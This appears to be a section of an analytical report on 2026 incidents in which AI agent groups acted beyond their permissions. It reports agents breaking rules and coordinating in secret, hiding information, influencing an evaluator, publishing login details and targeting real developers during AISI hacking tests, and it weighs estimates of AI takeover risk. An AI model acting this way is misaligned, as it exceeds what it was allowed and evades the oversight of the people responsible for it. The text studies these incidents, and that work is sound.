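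The third is selection. When swarms are shut down, whether by monitoring or by accident, the most persistent and best hidden ones will survive. Anderson notes that the message board came back after OpenAI erased it, but this is weak support, because what survived was probably the model's training rather than a swarm. Anderson also expects accounts of the incident to enter later models' training data, which could make such groups more likely. He doesn't expect a large effect unless similar incidents keep happening.

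Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is more alarmed. Six months earlier, the typical published case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. By comparison, Cotra puts the July incident "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. Cotra thinks another jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to maintain a hidden group inside an AI company, and that leading agents will probably be able to do this within six months. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that analysts also saw a significantly greater risk of AI escaping human control.

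Cotra's percentage is a personal impression, and Cotra acknowledges that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. One reader suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because communicating, hiding information and influencing an evaluator are useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation fits the July transcripts better than a hidden plan does. But it is little reassurance about the future, because a group could do great harm while pursuing an ordinary task.

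### Mythos 5 agents in separate test runs

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents built on another company's model also cooperated without permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking challenges, with internet access enabled and the developers' anti-hacking filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

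One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents reused them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details for other agents to find, and later wrote instructions for how they should coordinate.

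These cases make it less likely that unsanctioned cooperation is peculiar to one OpenAI model. They do not rule out subagent training as the cause, because Anderson thinks Anthropic probably does similar training, though he says this needs confirming. They also suggest that agents can break rules even when the task is possible. Faulty prompts led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

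AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their assigned challenge. It describes nothing like the OpenAI group's hierarchy or self-sacrifice, and an agent gives up very little by leaving an account for the next one. Some of the similarities required no contact between agents. According to iTnews, four Mythos 5 runs independently used public services to connect their attack tools to the internet, which is correlated behaviour.

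The AI Village's organisers compared their agents with OpenAI's and recognised in both self-appointed leaders, division of labour and subgroups with their own projects. The Village agents had safeguards against hacking, and nobody rewarded them for reaching their goals. Leadership and teamwork can therefore appear without a dangerous aim or strong pressure to score well, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI's group had a goal of its own.

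The incident mainly supports the explanation that the agents pursued an assigned goal by unwelcome means, while contagion helped draw them into the attack. The risks they took for one another are the strongest sign so far of a system-level goal, but their training and each agent's willingness to help its peers can explain those risks without such a goal.
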